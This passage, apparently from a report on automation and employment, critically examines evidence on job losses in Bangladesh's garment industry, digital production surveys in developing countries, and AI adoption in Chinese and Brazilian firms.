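- Knitting: computerised machines knit sweaters from yarn. One worker can run ten of them, according to Bangladesh Pratidin, a newspaper.
- Spreading: a machine lays out the fabric in layers for cutting. One factory manager said this job now takes one worker instead of seven, according to FashionUnited's *Study*, an article about research by BRAC University in Dhaka.
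- Cutting: a computer guides a blade through many layers at once.
- Thread trimming: the sewing machine cuts its own thread, which someone used to do with scissors.
- Pockets: a special machine attaches welt pockets, which sit inside a slit in the cloth. The same article describes a fall from seven workers to three.

The BRAC researchers divided production into ten stages, from spinning to shipping, and found that only spinning, dyeing and fabric preparation were fully automated. Sewing, which employs most of the workers, was still semi-automated. In *Linkages among automation, job displacement and reshoring*, Hoque, Rasiah and colleagues (2022) expect that people will keep sewing fashionable and complicated clothes, but that machines may replace many of the workers who make basic ones.

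Automated machines are expensive for a low-wage industry. A manual sweater machine costs 100,000 to 150,000 taka and an automated one costs 1 million to 1.5 million, according to Bangladesh Pratidin. Biswas (2026), in *Harte Zeiten für die Frauen an den Nähmaschinen* ("Hard Times for the Women at the Sewing Machines"), describes a garment presser who earned about $118 a month. At that wage and an exchange rate of about 120 taka to the dollar, a factory that replaced ten manual machines with ten automated ones and saved nine workers would need six to nine years to recover the extra cost. If each automated machine knitted as much as four manual ones, the ten would replace 40 machines and save 39 workers, and the factory would recover the extra cost in about a year. The investment makes most sense for a factory with enough orders to keep fast machines busy.

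### The 30.58 per cent figure

The most widely quoted evidence on jobs comes from the BRAC University study. Between August and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 429 garment workers in Dhaka, Gazipur and Narayanganj, interviewed 26 other people with knowledge of the industry and held four group discussions. The Bangladesh Labour Foundation, a workers' welfare organisation, commissioned the study with support from Solidaridad Network Asia, a development organisation.

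Textination's *Bangladesh* (2025) reproduces the foundation's summary of the results:

| Part of the industry | Fall in workers |
|---|---|
| All production processes | 30.58% |
| Sweater factories, per production line | 37.03% |
| Woven-garment factories, per production line | 27.23% |
| Cutting | 48.34% |
| Sewing | 26.57% |

Most of the displaced workers were helpers, who assist machine operators and do simple tasks such as trimming threads.

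News reports applied these figures to the whole industry. An article at the time of the launch was headlined *Automation replaced 31% of garment workers*, although its text described a reduced need for labour in the production process. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Bangladesh* (2025) repeats a trade publication's description of a 30.58 per cent cut in "overall employment". The foundation's summary encourages this reading by calling the figure a decline in the "total workforce". But the breakdown by type of factory is per production line, and a factory can have fewer workers on each line without cutting its total workforce if it adds enough lines.

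A hypothetical polo-shirt factory has 14 lines, each with 50 workers and an output of 90 shirts an hour. New machines cut each line to 35 workers and raise its output to 140 shirts an hour, the same increase that one real polo-shirt maker reported to the BRAC researchers.

| | Lines | Shirts per hour | Workers in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new machines | 14 | 1,260 | 700 |
| After, with the same orders | 9 | 1,260 | 315 |
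| After, with the same number of lines | 14 | 1,960 | 490 |
| After, with enough orders for 20 lines | 20 | 2,800 | 700 |

After the change, each line has 30 per cent fewer workers in all three cases, but the factory's total workforce falls by 55 per cent, falls by 30 per cent or stays the same, depending on orders. The per-line figure can therefore understate or overstate job losses. To keep all 700 workers, the factory must sell more than twice as many shirts.

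Even then, business stealing could reduce employment elsewhere. If all 1,540 extra shirts an hour replace shirts made by Bangladeshi rivals that still use the old lines, those rivals need about 860 fewer workers.

The study also lacked a comparison group. In its *Terms of Reference (TOR)* for the research, the foundation asked for worker interviews, group discussions and an assessment of automation in factories, but not for a comparison with similar factories that had kept their old machines. Some of the fall may have had other causes, such as reorganisation after the pandemic. Neither the foundation's summary nor the newspaper report of the launch gives the number of factories or says when the decline began. FashionUnited worked from an executive summary because the full study had not been published.

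The survey provides little evidence about what happened to people who lost their jobs, because it was designed to choose factories at random and then workers within them, which leaves out anyone who had already gone. The design included only four case studies of discharged workers. Shahidur Rahman, a BRAC professor who presented the findings, said that some workers had lost their jobs while others had learned to run the new machines or moved to other sections. Rahman said that usually only large factories could afford to move people.

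The survey gives better evidence on workers who stayed. Their average overtime fell from 20 hours a week to 11. With a 48-hour basic week, total hours per person fell by 13 per cent, so counting workers alone understates the fall in labour demand. About 78 per cent reported more leisure time, but they also lost overtime pay, and the researchers found no significant rise in income to make up for it. Among workers who had moved to automated machines, 85 per cent reported less physical strain. Two-fifths of those surveyed had received no formal training.

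### A projection of 1.8 million lost jobs

Uddin and Islam (2024), in *How would Automation Impact Employment in the Manufacturing Sector of Bangladesh?*, calculated that a 50 per cent rise in productivity from new technology would eliminate 1.8 million of the country's 5.3 million manufacturing jobs. Islam, a researcher at the Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies (BIDS), told the press that the garment industry alone could lose one million jobs.

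Uddin and Islam first run a regression on two rounds of a national manufacturing survey to estimate how much output goes with a given amount of labour and capital, after allowing for differences between regions and years. They use the output that these factors leave unexplained, called the Solow residual, as their measure of technology, though it can also reflect better management, power cuts and errors in the data. They then raise technology by 15, 30 or 50 per cent, hold other things fixed and calculate how many fewer workers the industry would need.

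Simple division gives almost the same answers:

| Rise in productivity | Jobs lost in the projection | Jobs lost if 5.3 million workers are divided by 1.15, 1.3 or 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 688,000 | 691,000 |
| 30% | 1.22 million | 1.22 million |
| 50% | 1.8 million | 1.77 million |

The last column is based on the assumption that factories make the same amount as before with proportionately fewer people. Its figures closely match the projected losses, which suggests that the projections rest on a similar assumption rather than on survey evidence about automation. With output fixed, there is no scale effect, so higher productivity can only reduce employment.

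When Uddin and Islam also assumed that the industry would grow by 10 per cent a year, manufacturing gained a net 2.02 million jobs by 2025. They add that the losses would not occur if the technology helped workers instead of replacing them. The 50 per cent rise is in productivity, which is a much larger change than buying 50 per cent more machines. Press coverage wrongly described it as a rise in the use of technology.

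### What happens as factories expand

Hoque and colleagues interviewed 27 people about automation in the Bangladeshi clothing industry. The interviewees' accounts suggest that a factory first needs fewer workers in each automated section, then grows and hires again, but employs fewer unskilled people in the long run. One would expect this sequence if the scale effect took time to build up. However, people still working in the industry know more about factories that survived than about those that closed.

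Denim makers report large labor savings. The head of one company said a line that once needed about 90 workers could run with nearly half as many, according to Apparel Resources, a trade publication. Such statements describe what a machine can do, and managers have reason to mention their best results.

A BIDS study of technology in the industry found that the ratio of workers to the value of machinery fell from 4.13 to 2.15. Apparel Resources misreported this as between 2.15 and 4.13 workers losing their jobs for every $1 million spent on new equipment. A factory can halve the ratio without dismissing anyone if it doubles the value of its machines.

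None of this evidence compares factories that bought the machines with similar ones that did not, before and after the purchase. Bangladesh imports most of its garment machinery, so researchers could in principle use customs records to find out when each factory automated, as researchers have done for importers in Indonesia. They could then survey the factories about how many men and women worked there each year.

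### Women's shrinking share

Women held about four in five garment jobs in the industry's early years and hold just over half now. GIZ (2025), the German development agency, repeats a series of estimates from an earlier study, adding that it could not trace the original data:

| Year | Women's share of garment workers | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1994 | 80% | manufacturers' association |
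| 2005 | 70% | manufacturers' association |
| 2010 | 63.4% | UN Women |
| 2016 | 53.2% | Centre for Policy Dialogue, a think tank |
| 2017 | 61.2% | South Asian Network on Economic Modeling |
| 2021 | 53.65% | BRAC University and partners |

The eight-point gap between 2016 and 2017 must come mostly from differences in survey method. Rahman, who also led the research behind the 2021 figure, told The Financial Express that the surveys used different methods but that the downward trend was clear. The number of women can still rise while their share falls. If a workforce grows from one million to four million and women's share falls from 80 to 53 per cent, the number of women rises from 800,000 to more than two million.

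IANS's *Women losing jobs in Bangladesh's ready-made garment industry* (2026) summarises the main ways new machines could reduce women's share of garment jobs. Some machines require skills that employers have rarely taught women. Expensive machines pay for themselves sooner if they run all night, and employers are reluctant to put women on night shifts because of safety concerns. Nearly a third of female garment workers had not completed primary school, compared with 18 per cent of men, according to a 2022 report by the consultancy FSG.

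The BRAC survey fits this account. Half of the male operators could run at least two kinds of machine, while women typically knew one. Women also received less training. Sixty-two per cent of the workers surveyed said that women had been replaced, but "replaced" covered both women who moved to other roles and women who lost their jobs, so the figure does not measure how many left the industry.

The timing gives less support to machines as the main cause of the decline. One study reported by Apparel Resources put women's share at 54.22 per cent in 2015, 53.89 per cent in 2018 and 53.65 per cent in 2021. Most of the decline had happened by 2015, and the share hardly changed over the next six years as factories continued to automate. The BIDS study found that women's share rose in woven-garment factories, although the BRAC study found 27 per cent fewer workers per line there. Machines may have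 displaced men and women in similar proportions in those factories.

Women also leave for reasons that have little to do with technology. Former workers mention poor conditions during pregnancy, a lack of childcare and the difficulty of combining factory shifts with work at home. Many went back to their villages during the 2020 lockdown and stayed. The Financial Express reported that the president of the knitwear manufacturers' association blames both these departures and automated machinery. No study has measured how much each contributed.

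### The layoffs of 2026

More than 19,000 garment workers lost their jobs in the first half of 2026, according to Biswas. That is about half a per cent of a workforce of four million. Employers and officials mostly attributed the cuts to a lack of orders and money. In August, Alliance Knit Composite, a factory near Dhaka, announced 565 job cuts and cited poor business, too little work and insufficient bank finance. Clothing exports fell by 1.64 per cent in the year to June 2026, while factories faced power cuts and loans at 12 to 15 per cent interest.

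The commerce minister told Parliament that global and domestic shocks had closed 402 garment factories between July 2023 and June 2026, according to Daily FT's *402 garment factories shut in Bangladesh over three years* (2026). When a factory closes, everyone in it loses their job, whatever machines it used. Automation could still have contributed to the closures if it helped rivals win some of the orders by producing more cheaply and quickly. Officials would attribute such a closure to lost orders, and the available figures do not show where the orders went.

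Labour unrest caused further stoppages in the autumn. Lawler (2026) reported in *Garment factories close amid worker protests in Bangladesh* that protests over the minimum wage had closed "hundreds" of factories by early November. In mid-November at least 13 plants in Gazipur shut indefinitely, according to Saudi Gazette's *Bangladesh garment industry in crisis as worker strike spreads* (2026). Workers may return when a plant reopens after a strike, so these closures should not be counted as lost jobs.

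The protests could still affect automation later if they lead to higher pay. When minimum wages rose in China and Türkiye, some firms responded by buying robots, and Bangladeshi factories might respond by buying more automatic cutters and knitting machines. Any resulting job losses would come after the current slump began, and without factory records they would be hard to distinguish from losses caused by the slump.

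## Digital production technologies in Ghana, Thailand and other surveyed countries

Customs records can show that a factory imported a robot or a cutting machine, but they miss most of the software that firms use to take orders, track stock and plan production. Researchers therefore usually have to ask firms which technologies they use. Between 2017 and 2019, they surveyed manufacturers in Argentina, Brazil, Ghana, Thailand and Viet Nam. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) commissioned the surveys in Ghana, Thailand and Viet Nam. *A comparative analysis on digitalization in manufacturing industries in selected developing countries* (Kupfer, Ferraz and Torracca, 2019) combines the answers of 1,158 firms in all five countries.

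Only 18 of those firms had reached the highest level of technology. Managers in every country except Brazil said how they expected digital technology to change their workforce, but the surveys did not track employment before and after firms adopted it.

### From faxed orders to smart production

The surveys sort technology into four generations. The first is "rigid" production, in which each digital tool does one isolated job. In the second, "lean" production, firms partly link two or more activities, such as design and manufacturing. In the third, firms connect all their activities, and in the fourth, "smart" production, they also use the resulting data to guide decisions, sometimes with artificial intelligence.

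| Generation | Example in production | Example in ordering supplies |
|---|---|---|
| First | Stand-alone automated machines | Orders by fax |
| Second | Software that directs several machines | Orders by email |
| Third | An automated system that runs the process | A digital system for orders, stock and payments |
| Fourth | Machines that communicate with one another | Real-time links with suppliers |

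Each firm received a score from one to four for each of five activities. Kupfer and colleagues dropped the lowest score because some firms don't need one of the activities. A contract manufacturer, for example, may never design a product. They added up the other four scores. A total of 4 to 6 put the firm in the first generation, 7 to 9 in the second, 10 to 12 in the third and 13 to 16 in the fourth.

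This method can give surprising results, as two hypothetical firms show:

| Activity | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with suppliers | 3 | 1 |
| Product development | 3 | 1 |
| Production | 1 | 4 |
| Dealing with customers | 3 | 1 |
| General management | 4 | 1 |
| Total without the lowest score | 13 | 7 |
| Generation | Fourth | Second |

Firm A reaches the top level although its production line is the most basic kind on the scale. Firm B is classed as second-generation, but its production is highly automated, and this is where machines are most likely to replace factory workers. The scale therefore measures how digital a whole company is and is a poor guide to how many factory workers it needs.

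### How many firms reached the top level

| Country and year of survey | Firms | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2017 | 328 | 29.0% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Argentina, 2018 | 171 | 37.4% | 42.7% | 17.0% | 2.9% |
| Viet Nam, 2019 | 262 | 83.2% | 13.7% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Thailand, 2019 | 200 | 73.5% | 21.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Ghana, 2019 | 197 | 88.8% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 0% |

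The 0.4 per cent in Viet Nam is a single firm. In the three countries surveyed in 2019, the first-generation column also includes firms with no digital technology. UNIDO's *Industrial Development Report 2020* (2019) counts these analogue firms separately, at 69 per cent of the firms in Ghana, 8 per cent in Viet Nam and 6 per cent in Thailand.

Brazil looks the most advanced partly because its survey left out firms with fewer than 100 employees. Among Argentine firms with at least 100 employees, 42 per cent had reached the third or fourth generation, compared with 29 per cent in Brazil. But only 38 Argentine firms of that size took part, so it is uncertain which of the two countries is ahead.

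The samples also differ in coverage. The Vietnamese firms were all in the Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City areas. Ghana had too few car and electronics makers to survey, so its sample covers food, textiles, furniture, metal products and plastics. All the Ghanaian firms had at least 20 employees and appeared in an official database, but Delera, Pietrobelli and colleagues report in *Are emerging economies already engaging with Industry 4.0 technologies?* that about 90 per cent of the country's firms are unregistered. The typical Ghanaian firm therefore probably uses even less digital technology than the firms surveyed.

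### Value chains and productivity

In their full 2022 study, Delera and colleagues used the data from Ghana, Thailand and Viet Nam to examine which firms adopt advanced technology. They counted a firm as part of a global value chain if it exported parts or materials, both imported and exported on a substantial scale, or worked under contract for a foreign company. Such firms were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to use advanced digital technologies, a large difference given that fewer than 4 per cent of all the firms used them.

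Larger firms were also more likely to adopt, as were firms that invested in research, training or new machinery. Adoption was more common where other firms in the same industry and area had already adopted, which suggests that firms learned from suppliers and competitors. But neighbouring firms could also have adopted for a shared reason, such as a good local internet connection or a demanding foreign buyer.

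Advanced firms had much higher labour productivity, but the estimate is imprecise, partly because there were so few of them. Kupfer and colleagues counted only about 21 firms at the third or fourth generation, out of 659 in the three countries. A few unusually successful companies could account for much of the difference. Delera and colleagues tried an instrumental variable and also compared similar firms, but they acknowledge that a survey from a single year cannot show whether technology made firms productive or productive firms bought more technology. Even if technology did raise productivity, employment could rise or fall, depending on how much sales grew.

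Firms in value chains also depend on technology in their customers' factories. UNIDO reports that in a 2013–2015 survey of about 2,500 manufacturers in eight European countries, 5.9 per cent had brought production home from abroad and 16.9 per cent had moved production abroad. Firms that used more digital technology were more likely to bring production back, but firms that brought it back from emerging economies mostly did so for flexible logistics, not to save on labour. These are percentages of firms, so they do not measure how many jobs moved.

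### What managers expected to happen to jobs

The surveys used employment forecasts only from firms that were already fairly advanced or were preparing to become so. To identify them, Kupfer and colleagues calculated a readiness score:

readiness = current generation + (expected generation − current generation) × preparation

Preparation is zero if the firm has done nothing, one-third if it has begun studying the change, two-thirds if it has a plan and one if it is carrying the plan out. A first-generation firm that expects to reach the third generation scores 1 if it has done nothing and 2.3 if it has a plan. The employment results exclude firms that scored 2 or less, which leaves about 212 firms in Argentina, Ghana, Thailand and Viet Nam.

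Their managers said how digital technology would affect the number of employees in each activity over the next five to ten years:

| Activity | Fewer employees | No change | More employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Dealing with suppliers | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| Customer service | 39% | 30% | 32% |
| General management | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Product development | 23% | 36% | 42% |
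| All answers | 35% | 35% | 30% |

UNIDO summarises these answers as showing that most firms expected to keep or increase their workforce. While 65 per cent of the answers predicted no change or an increase, 70 per cent predicted no change or a cut. More managers expected to lose production workers than to add them, and product development was the only activity in which expected increases clearly outnumbered expected cuts.

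Managers' expectations about employment differed sharply between countries. In Thailand, a majority expected more employees in every activity, while most in Ghana expected fewer, though the Ghanaian result comes from only about 18 firms. Argentine managers mostly expected little change. In Viet Nam, 57.5 per cent expected to employ fewer people in production, but Arias and colleagues found that employment grew faster in the Vietnamese districts most exposed to robots. The two Vietnamese findings can both be true if the scale effect was larger than managers expected, or if new factories added jobs that managers of existing firms would not have counted.

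The survey answers cannot be used to estimate how many jobs will be gained or lost, because a firm that expects to cut two jobs counts as much as one that expects to add 500. Managers also may not know how competitors will respond to the same technology.

Firms also seem optimistic about how quickly they will adopt new technology. In Ghana, 32 per cent of firms expected to reach the fourth generation of digital production technology within five to ten years, although none had reached it in 2019 and few had plans consistent with that expectation. If firms adopt more slowly than they expect, any resulting job losses or gains will also come later.

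Managers agreed more about skills. At the time of the survey, 56 per cent considered skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics important when hiring, and 83 per cent expected them to be important in the future. The corresponding shares were 72 and 91 per cent for skills in working with machines, 85 and 95 per cent for soft skills such as teamwork, and 50 and 61 per cent even for skills in manual and repetitive tasks. These managers evidently expected to need more technical staff but did not expect manual work to disappear.

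UNIDO also compared firms' existing workforces in Ghana, Thailand and Viet Nam. The more digitally prepared firms employed a larger share of technically qualified people and a smaller share of women, although women made up more of their technical staff than in other firms. These differences are consistent with skill upgrading, but the prepared firms may have employed more technical staff before they adopted any digital production technologies.

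### Innovative firms in India

For India, UNIDO used a 2013–2014 World Bank survey that asked firms about past changes in employment. It classified firms as "digital leaders" if they had introduced new products and processes, automated some work, spent money on research and used computers and software widely. These leaders made up 0.1 to 3 per cent of firms in the 15 African and South Asian countries it examined.

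Most of the Indian digital leaders reported employing more skilled workers, and they also reported gains in unskilled employment. UNIDO takes this as a sign that digital technology and job growth can go together.

That conclusion is less secure because the survey question covered jobs that firms added as a result of a new product. A new product that sells well creates work whether or not the firm automates. The employment comparison also excludes firms with no new product. UNIDO itself notes that extra demand may have hidden job losses caused by technology.

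The World Bank has since surveyed firms' technology in more detail. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022), which describes the results, also links more advanced technology with job growth. The surveys cover ordinary equipment and business software as well as the newest technologies, which makes them more relevant to poor countries than a count of robots. But as with robots, the firms that upgraded may already have been growing.

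### Layoffs during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare digital and non-digital firms during the same crisis. UNIDO surveyed about 4,000 manufacturers in 26 developing countries. Calza and Lavopa report in *Digitalization and industrial resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic* that these firms had laid off an average of around 16 per cent of their workers since the pandemic began. Annual profits fell by 27 per cent between 2019 and 2020.

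During the crisis, digitally advanced firms tended to suffer less than others of a similar size in terms of layoffs, sales and profits. They also made more changes to their business in response. Digital systems may have helped them move office work online and reorganise production so that people could keep their distance.

Calza, Lavopa and Zagato (2023), in *Advanced digitalisation and resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic*, concluded that advanced technologies helped firms absorb the shock of the pandemic. They controlled for size, ownership, exporting, participation in value chains and other factors. But digitally advanced firms may also have had more cash, better managers or products that people kept buying during lockdowns, any of which could have protected jobs without digital technology.

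The pandemic survey's sample may also have been unrepresentative. Most of the countries lacked a complete list of firms to sample from, and the researchers had to collect answers online or by telephone. Firms already comfortable with the internet were more likely to respond, and firms that had closed could not. This may partly explain why the share of digitally advanced firms approached 16 per cent in some regions, compared with about 3 per cent in Ghana, Thailand and Viet Nam in 2019. The pandemic survey also defined advanced technology differently, so the two figures cannot be used to measure how fast it spread.

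Fewer layoffs in a crisis would benefit workers, but a firm can protect its existing staff for a year and then hire fewer people over the following decade. The survey provides no evidence about employment in normal times.

### Imported machines that need few workers

In very poor countries, technology can limit factory jobs without displacing anyone. Most industrial machinery is designed for high-wage countries, so it needs few operators. A firm in a low-wage country may still buy it because simpler equipment cannot make the product to the required standard, or because manufacturers no longer sell a version that uses more workers.

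Suppose an investor has $2 million to spend on equipment for a food factory. The factory would employ 200 people with simple machines that cost $10,000 per worker, but only 25 with an imported line that costs $80,000 per worker. If the investor chooses the imported line, a study of the factory would find that it created 25 jobs. The other 175 would not appear in any record of layoffs, because they never existed.

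Whether the country has lost those 175 jobs depends on the alternative. If food from the simpler factory would be too expensive or too poor in quality to sell, the choice is between 25 jobs and none. If the imported line takes customers from workshops that employ 100 people, the country may end up with fewer jobs overall, despite the 25 new ones.

UNIDO's 2019 study of technologically advanced firms in eight developing countries suggests why owners choose digital production technologies. New-Tek, which makes solar panels in Kyrgyzstan, uses a fully automated line, and the quality of its panels earned it the certificates it needed to sell in the European Union and the United States. In Morocco, Thales 3D prints metal parts for aircraft. None of the firms gave low labour costs as a major reason for its location, and they were more interested in skilled people, nearby customers and local industry.

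Such firms may also create few jobs at local suppliers. Most of these firms relied on foreign suppliers that could match their speed and quality, although Thales 3D used local companies with conventional equipment to finish its parts. UNIDO compares such advanced firms to islands because the companies around them still use much older technology.

Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik (2021) found a similar divide in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, which follows manufacturers in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017. Large firms became more productive but added few jobs. Small firms took on many more workers, but their productivity did not grow. Manufacturing employment could therefore rise while most new workers were in low-productivity jobs.

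They suggest that large firms hired so few people because their production methods required a lot of capital. In both countries, large manufacturers used about as much capital per worker as firms in the far richer Czech Republic. This fits the example of the imported line, since a firm with such equipment can raise its output considerably with only a few more operators.

Expensive credit, power cuts or a small domestic market could also have kept productive firms from expanding. If so, more labour-intensive machines alone would not have created many jobs, because the firms would still have lacked customers or the means to serve them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing factories that make the same product for the same market with different equipment. They would also need to include competing small workshops, many of which are unregistered and missing from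 ordinary business surveys.

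## Artificial intelligence in Chinese and Brazilian firms

Most industrial robots repeat preprogrammed motions. Artificial intelligence (AI) learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions, give advice or produce new content, so it can respond to situations nobody planned for. In Brazil, AI seems to have increased employment in production jobs and reduced it in office jobs. Research on Chinese manufacturers found that demand shifted away from low-skilled workers, but much of this research measures AI indirectly and does not count jobs.

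### What AI does in a factory

A programmed robot will weld a cracked part unless someone has written a rule for detecting cracks. An AI inspection system learns to recognize defects from pictures of good and bad parts. *AI in the Office and the Factory* (de Souza, 2025) describes one such system, which the Brazilian developer Tbit supplied to a dog food factory. The system picked out defective units for removal and sent the defect rates to the factory's control software, which used them to recalibrate machines, adjust the ingredients and guide the operators.

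AI can also predict faults. iMachine, a program from another Brazilian company, Techplus, analyses readings from sensors on factory equipment, schedules repairs before machines break down and helps people operate them. It also plans maintenance and manages stock, which used to be office work. Engineering studies cited by de Souza suggest that such programs can cut unplanned stoppages by up to half.

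In Brazil, about 40 per cent of the production software that uses AI schedules and coordinates work, which is the most common use. Quality inspection accounts for 21 per cent. "Production" is defined loosely, since one of the scheduling systems belongs to Copel, an electricity distributor, and predicts power cuts so that repair crews can go out early.

Fewer stoppages can add or remove jobs. Suppose a factory has nine machines, each with one operator. Each machine runs 80 hours a week and stands idle for 20. With software that halves the idle time, each machine runs 90 hours. If orders stay the same, eight machines can now do the work of nine (8 × 90 = 9 × 80), and the factory needs one fewer operator. If lower costs bring in enough orders for a tenth machine, the factory needs one more operator.

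### What studies count as AI

Customs records do not show when a factory starts using a fault-prediction program, so researchers look for other signs of AI. Some of these have little to do with AI in production:

| What researchers count | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Many robots use no AI |
| Government pilot projects | Officials choose the firms, and a project can include ordinary automation |
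| Words in annual reports | Firms may mention AI to impress investors, or because they sell it |
| Patents | A firm may patent AI for its products and use none in its factories |
| Job adverts for AI specialists | A factory that buys finished software may not need any |

Broad survey categories cause similar confusion. A survey by Brazil's national statistics agency found that about 89.1 per cent of industrial firms with at least 100 workers used an "advanced digital technology" in 2024, a category that covers much more than AI (reported in Jornal Empresas & Negócios, 2025). In the 2017 survey used by Kupfer and colleagues, only 3.7 per cent of Brazilian firms of the same size had reached the top level of digital technology. Technology spread between the two surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions.

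### Chinese manufacturers from 2011 to 2017

Xie, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Does artificial intelligence affect the pattern of skill demand?*, used matching and difference-in-differences to compare Chinese manufacturers that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. The abstract does not define AI adoption, which matters because many researchers at the time used the term for robots.

The relative demand for low-skilled workers fell in every region of China. The relative demand for high-skilled workers rose only in the east, where it rose more the longer a firm had used AI. Overall, the relative demand for low-skilled workers fell twice as much as the relative demand for high-skilled workers rose.

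These are changes in the mix of workers, so they do not show how many jobs firms added or cut. A growing firm can employ more low-skilled workers even as their share of its workforce falls, just as the number of women in Bangladesh's garment factories could rise while their share fell.

Xie and colleagues report that low-skilled workers lost out first in high-tech firms, which are mostly in eastern China. They also argue that government efforts to create low-skilled jobs by moving factories from the east to central and western China failed because of AI. Relative demand for low-skilled workers fell in all regions, which is consistent with this argument but is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Factories that move inland may also hire few people because they buy new equipment or have trouble reaching customers.

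As in the robot studies, matching cannot control for a new contract that leads a firm to hire engineers and buy AI software at the same time.

Huo, Ruan and Cui (2024), in *"Machine replacement" or "job creation"?*, used data on Chinese manufacturing for 2011 to 2020 and found that employment first fell as AI spread and later rose, a U-shaped relationship. One would expect this pattern if firms replace workers quickly and win new customers slowly. But the data describe industries rather than individual firms, and the upward part of the curve could come from industries such as electronics, which used a lot of automation and were growing anyway.

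### Pilot projects and listed companies

China's government has selected manufacturers for "smart manufacturing" and similar pilot projects, and researchers use the selection dates to study the technology's effects. *Does digital transformation promote labor structure optimization in manufacturing enterprises?* examines a pilot programme for combining manufacturing with the internet. It covers 2,445 manufacturers listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, with data from 2013. Firms joined at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at each firm after selection with changes at firms outside the programme.

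Such a comparison measures the effect of being in a pilot, which may bring subsidies, publicity and easier credit as well as technology. Officials may also choose firms that are already modernising, and firms outside the programme can buy the same software. The outcome in this study is the make-up of the workforce, so a firm could "optimise" it by hiring engineers or by cutting assembly workers.

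In *The impact of intelligent manufacturing on labor productivity*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues also studied listed Chinese manufacturers, but they measured productivity, which can rise whether a firm adds or cuts jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* measures AI adoption from the text of listed firms' annual reports and from AI-related regulatory documents. When a firm's AI intensity was 10 percentage points higher, the share of income going to its workers was 2.3 points higher. The researchers found no sign that machines had replaced labour and attribute the gain to AI working well alongside skilled staff.

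The gain in labour's share was about 17 per cent of the average share, which implies an average of 13.5 per cent. In the Indonesian plants that Calì and Presidente studied, workers received 61.5 per cent of value added, so the Chinese study probably divided pay by something larger than value added, such as revenue. Labour's share can rise while jobs disappear. A firm that replaces ten assemblers earning $6,000 a year with six engineers earning $15,000 raises its wage bill from $60,000 to $90,000 and employs four fewer people.

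*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) uses 14 million online job adverts placed by Chinese listed firms between 2018 and 2022. Firms that adopted AI asked for a wider range of skills, including some that international skill lists left out in 2018 but included in their 2022 update. The researchers think that AI helps firms describe jobs more precisely and anticipate the skills they will need. If so, these firms' adverts may list more skills partly because they are better written, rather than because the jobs are harder. The study does not estimate how many people the firms employed.

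Listed companies are also a poor sample of Chinese factories. They are usually large and can raise money from shareholders to pay for software, sensors and specialists. When one of them automates and takes orders from a small workshop, the workshop's job losses do not appear in data on listed companies. A listed company's headcount can cover many factories, offices and shops, so it may grow because the company opened a sales department or bought a competitor, which adds workers to its payroll without creating jobs.

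### Brazil's software register

De Souza measured AI from descriptions of software. Since 1987, Brazilian firms have been able to register programs with the National Institute of Industrial Property to obtain legal proof of ownership. Each entry states what the program is for and whether it uses AI, and an examiner checks the information. By 2016, 92 per cent of software firms more than two years old had registered at least one program. The number of firms that owned AI software grew about fivefold between 2013 and 2024.

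The register does not list the customers who use each program. Specialist firms write 81 per cent of Brazilian software and license it to many clients, so de Souza studied occupations instead of firms. The June 2026 version of the paper compares the official task descriptions of 2,641 occupations with the descriptions of AI programs:

exposure of occupation o in year t = Σ over AI programs registered by year t of [similarity between the program and o's tasks] × [estimated value of the program]

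De Souza estimated the value of 546 programs from how their owners' share prices moved around the time of registration, and used these estimates to predict the value of the other programs. The main results hardly changed when every program was given equal weight.

Take two invented programs, one that predicts machine faults and is worth $10 million, and one that handles payroll and is worth $5 million:

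| | Machine operator | Payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the fault program | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Similarity to the payroll program | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Exposure | 0.40 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 4.25 | 0.10 × 10 + 0.60 × 5 = 4.0 |

The two occupations have almost the same exposure to AI, although one program mainly helps the operator and the other could replace the clerk. Exposure measures where AI overlaps with people's work, but only the employment data can show whether AI helps workers or replaces them.

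Developers may write AI software for occupations that are already growing or shrinking, so de Souza needed an instrument to isolate the software's effect on employment. Programmers find it easier to write AI software in a programming language when others have discussed online how to use that language for AI. There is plenty of such discussion for R, a statistical language, but little for COBOL, which is common in banking. So AI for archivists, whose work overlaps with statistical analysis, became easier to develop than AI for bank tellers. De Souza measured the discussion with AI-related posts on programming mailing lists and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Posts on the site's Russian and Japanese versions, which few Brazilians can read, did not predict AI development in Brazil. This supports the idea that the posts affect AI development by making programming easier.

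### Fewer office jobs, more production jobs

The employment data cover formal jobs from 2003 to 2024. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more AI exposure.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Employment in all occupations | +2.2% |
| Employment in production occupations | +3.4% |
| Employment in administrative occupations | −2.6% |
| Employment of managers and professionals | little change |
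| Average wage | no significant change |
| Gap between high and low wages within an occupation | −1.8% |

Production occupations here include farming, mining and maintenance as well as manufacturing. The paper's introduction gives both the gain in production and the loss in administration as about 5 per cent, so the size of each change is less certain than its direction.

De Souza uses a simple model to explain how AI can have opposite effects in the two groups. Suppose AI makes the tasks in an occupation 1 per cent cheaper. Employment in that occupation then changes by roughly

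η ÷ (η + ψ) × (ψ − σ) per cent

Here ψ measures how much more of a task firms want when it becomes cheaper, σ measures how readily they replace workers with AI, and η measures how readily people move into the occupation when its pay rises. If η and ψ are both 2, employment rises by 0.5 per cent when σ is 1 and falls by 0.5 per cent when σ is 3. De Souza's explanation is that firms can easily replace people who process information, whereas people who act on information become more useful with better predictions.

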